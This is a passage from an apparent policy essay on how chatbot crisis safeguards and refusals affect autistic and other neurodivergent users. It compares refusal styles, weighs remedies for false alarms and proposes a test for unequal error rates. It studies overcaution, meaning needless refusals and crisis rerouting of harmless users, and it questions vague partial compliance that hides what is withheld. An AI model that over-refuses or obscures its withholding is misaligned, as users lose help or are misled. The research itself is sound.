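|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
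| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a related suggestion | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Plain refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Partial compliance was clearly the least unpopular way to withhold information. The style of reply made a large difference to most ratings, and the user's assigned motive made almost none. But the nine language models the researchers tested seldom used partial compliance, and reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it last.

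Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a design principle, but their participants' transparency ratings are a reason for caution. Participants rated a deliberately vague answer as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason, which suggests that many didn't realise the chatbot was withholding information. A user who takes the vague answer at face value may conclude that nothing more is known, or spend a long time rewording the question. This could be a particular problem for autistic people who read literally and want explicit information.

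The experiment can't show whether it is, because the researchers didn't record whether participants were neurodivergent. If 3% were autistic, that would be about 14 people, too few to analyze separately. None of the scenarios involved a suicidal user. A better style, which the experiment didn't include, might give the same general information and state plainly what it leaves out, for instance, "I can explain how this medicine works, but I won't suggest a dose."

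### Six remedies compared

Companies could combine several changes to reduce errors for neurodivergent users. These changes differ in how much the user has to reveal and in what could go wrong for someone in danger.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Privacy cost | Risk for someone in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better defaults for everyone | Helps users who never disclose anything | None | Low for clearer wording, higher for a narrower trigger |
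| A question before escalation | Lets the user correct a misreading | Small, as the user must answer a sensitive question | The user may say they are safe when they aren't |
| Notice of rerouting | Explains a sudden change of tone | Almost none | The user may learn which words to avoid |
| Stated communication preferences | Fits the person without a label | Moderate, as stored habits may hint at a diagnosis | An old preference may explain away a new crisis |
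| Disclosed diagnosis | Quick, and tells the company about a disability | High, as it is health information | The chatbot may attribute despair to the diagnosis |
| Appeal | Corrects mistakes and leaves a record of them | High if a person reads the conversation | People whom the safeguard missed don't appeal |

Better defaults should come first because they need no information about the user. The simplest is to answer the question and also show the helpline number. The woman with the humming light would learn whether to email, cook or wash her hair first, and seeing a number she didn't need would do her very little harm. Someone in danger would still see the number. This change doesn't alter the threshold, so it makes false positives less harmful without creating more false negatives.

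The chatbot could also ask what an ambiguous sentence means before it switches to a crisis script. A literal question with possible answers would probably work best, such as "Do you mean the office, or are you thinking about ending your life?" In the earlier worked example, the classifier flagged 135 people in danger and about 1,000 who were fine. Suppose four fifths of the users who are fine, and a tenth of those in danger, reply that they are safe. If the chatbot accepts all these replies, false alarms drop to about 200 and precision rises from 12% to 38%, but the system misses about 29 people in danger instead of 15.

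The chatbot can recover much of that loss by keeping the number visible whatever the user replies. Some autistic people fear being held in hospital and may answer "no" for that reason. The chatbot should also skip the question when someone has already said they intend to die.

When a conversation is rerouted, a message could name the new model, give the reason and explain how to switch back. Users already notice the change in tone, and without an explanation some may think they have done something wrong. The message might teach people to avoid certain words, but many respondents to the GPT-4o survey said they were already censoring themselves. A precise reason could reduce this self-censorship if it showed users that they can still talk about their feelings.

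Preferences such as "read me literally" or "ask one question at a time" suit people who have no diagnosis or don't want to share it. In Gupta and Buryi's experiment, explicit instructions reduced advice to mask, while a neurodivergent profile alone hardly did. Preferences become dangerous when users tell the chatbot what to ignore. Someone who writes "when I say I can't go on, I'm only tired" may one day say the same words in a real crisis. The settings page could therefore ask what would be different in a crisis, and invite the user to review the answers every few months.

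A diagnosis the user has disclosed is the least attractive basis for a safeguard, though users should remain free to mention one. Knowing that a user is autistic doesn't settle whether a company should raise or lower its threshold for intervening. Autistic people have a higher suicide rate, which is a reason to lower it, but if research confirms that they tend to write bluntly, that would be a reason to raise it. The company would also hold health information that could affect answers to unrelated questions for years.

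An appeal could start with a button marked "this was a mistake", and a person could review the case if the user agreed. Heung and colleagues' participants wanted something similar for filters. However, appeals would mostly report false alarms. In the worked example, about 1,000 people have a reason to complain about a false alarm, while the 15 whom the classifier missed may never know that it failed. If the company adjusted its threshold using complaints alone, it would keep raising the threshold, so it also needs a separate measure of missed danger.

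### A test for unequal errors

Such a measure requires conversations in which somebody knows whether the writer was in danger. Researchers could recruit autistic people, people with ADHD and neurotypical people, and ask them all to write about the same everyday situations, such as a moved desk, a missed train or a murder in a novel. Matching the topics would avoid the main weakness of the AI-text detector study. Each writer would then explain what they had meant.

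Dangerous conversations are harder to collect. People who have survived a suicidal crisis could reconstruct what they might have typed at the time, or volunteers could donate old conversations. Participants would need careful support in either case. Five autistic people withdrew from Goodwin and colleagues' research before it began because of mental health difficulties. Everyone in the pilot trial first made a wellbeing plan that named a trusted person to contact. Reconstructed messages may also be clearer than real ones, which would make a safeguard look better than it is.

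Next, clinicians and neurodivergent peers would independently judge whether the writer of each conversation needed help, without knowing who the writer was or how the safeguard had responded. Clinicians might recognise a risk that peers would dismiss, and peers might recognise an ordinary shutdown that clinicians would mistake for a risk. Where they disagree, the researchers should publish both judgements and the writer's account, because a majority vote would hide the most important disagreements.

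The researchers would then run every conversation through the complete product, including its router and banners, and count each kind of intervention. The necessary number of conversations depends on the gap they want to detect. For a false positive rate of p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the usual approximation is:

conversations per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

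The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 3.4%, as in the earlier example, requires about 580 harmless conversations per group. On average, there would be six false alarms in one group and 20 in the other.

For missed danger, telling 90% sensitivity from 78% takes only about 140 dangerous conversations per group.

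These figures assume that each conversation comes from a different person. If each person wrote five, and conversations by the same person tended to be similar (a correlation of 0.2), the test would need more harmless conversations, about 1,050 per group, but far fewer people to write them, about 210 per group.

A disabled-led organisation and a university could keep the test conversations private, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass, and rerun the test whenever a company changed its model or system prompt. The disabled-led organisation would also help decide beforehand which interventions count as errors and how large a gap is unacceptable.

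### Who takes part, and who decides

Critics of participatory research often object that its participants are unrepresentative, and these studies support that objection. In the safety-plan trial, 94% of participants were White and about two thirds had been to university. The average age at which they learned they were autistic was 31. Rodgers and colleagues reply that late diagnosis, low income and non-binary gender were also common in their sample, which may therefore resemble the autistic people at highest risk of suicide. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help predict how the plan would work for autistic people from ethnic minorities.

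Non-speaking people and people with intellectual disabilities are largely absent. The trial's protocol required participants to speak enough English to complete the assessments. This excludes people who can't speak but type fluently, although they may have more use for a text chatbot than most people. Researchers could interview them in writing. Many people with intellectual disabilities would need simpler materials, more time and a supporter of their choice. If only ten take part in a test, an error rate will mean little, but researchers can still describe every failure in detail.

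Parents sometimes fill this gap, and all five family members in Goodwin and colleagues' focus groups were mothers. A parent may notice a change that the person hasn't noticed, and according to Jacob Irwin's lawsuit, his mother took him to the emergency department. But a mother may want an alert about every worrying message while her adult son wants privacy. A company should ask parents what warning signs they notice, and ask disabled adults which safeguards they would accept in their own conversations.

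Autistic participants can be mistaken about safety too. People who write well and have had many false alarms may favour weaker safeguards than others need, and people who died after a safeguard failed can't give their opinion. A panel should therefore include people who survived a crisis that others missed and people bereaved by suicide. It should also see data on both false alarms and missed crises.

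Even a well-chosen panel achieves little if the company can ignore it, and the UN convention's duty to consult doesn't bind companies. A company could still pay its panel, give it votes on particular matters such as the trigger for rerouting, and let it delay a release until the tests are complete. This power should have some limits, since a panel shouldn't be able to remove legally required crisis referrals. But if autistic members say a trigger is too broad and the company keeps it, the company should at least publish its reasons and the error rates behind them.
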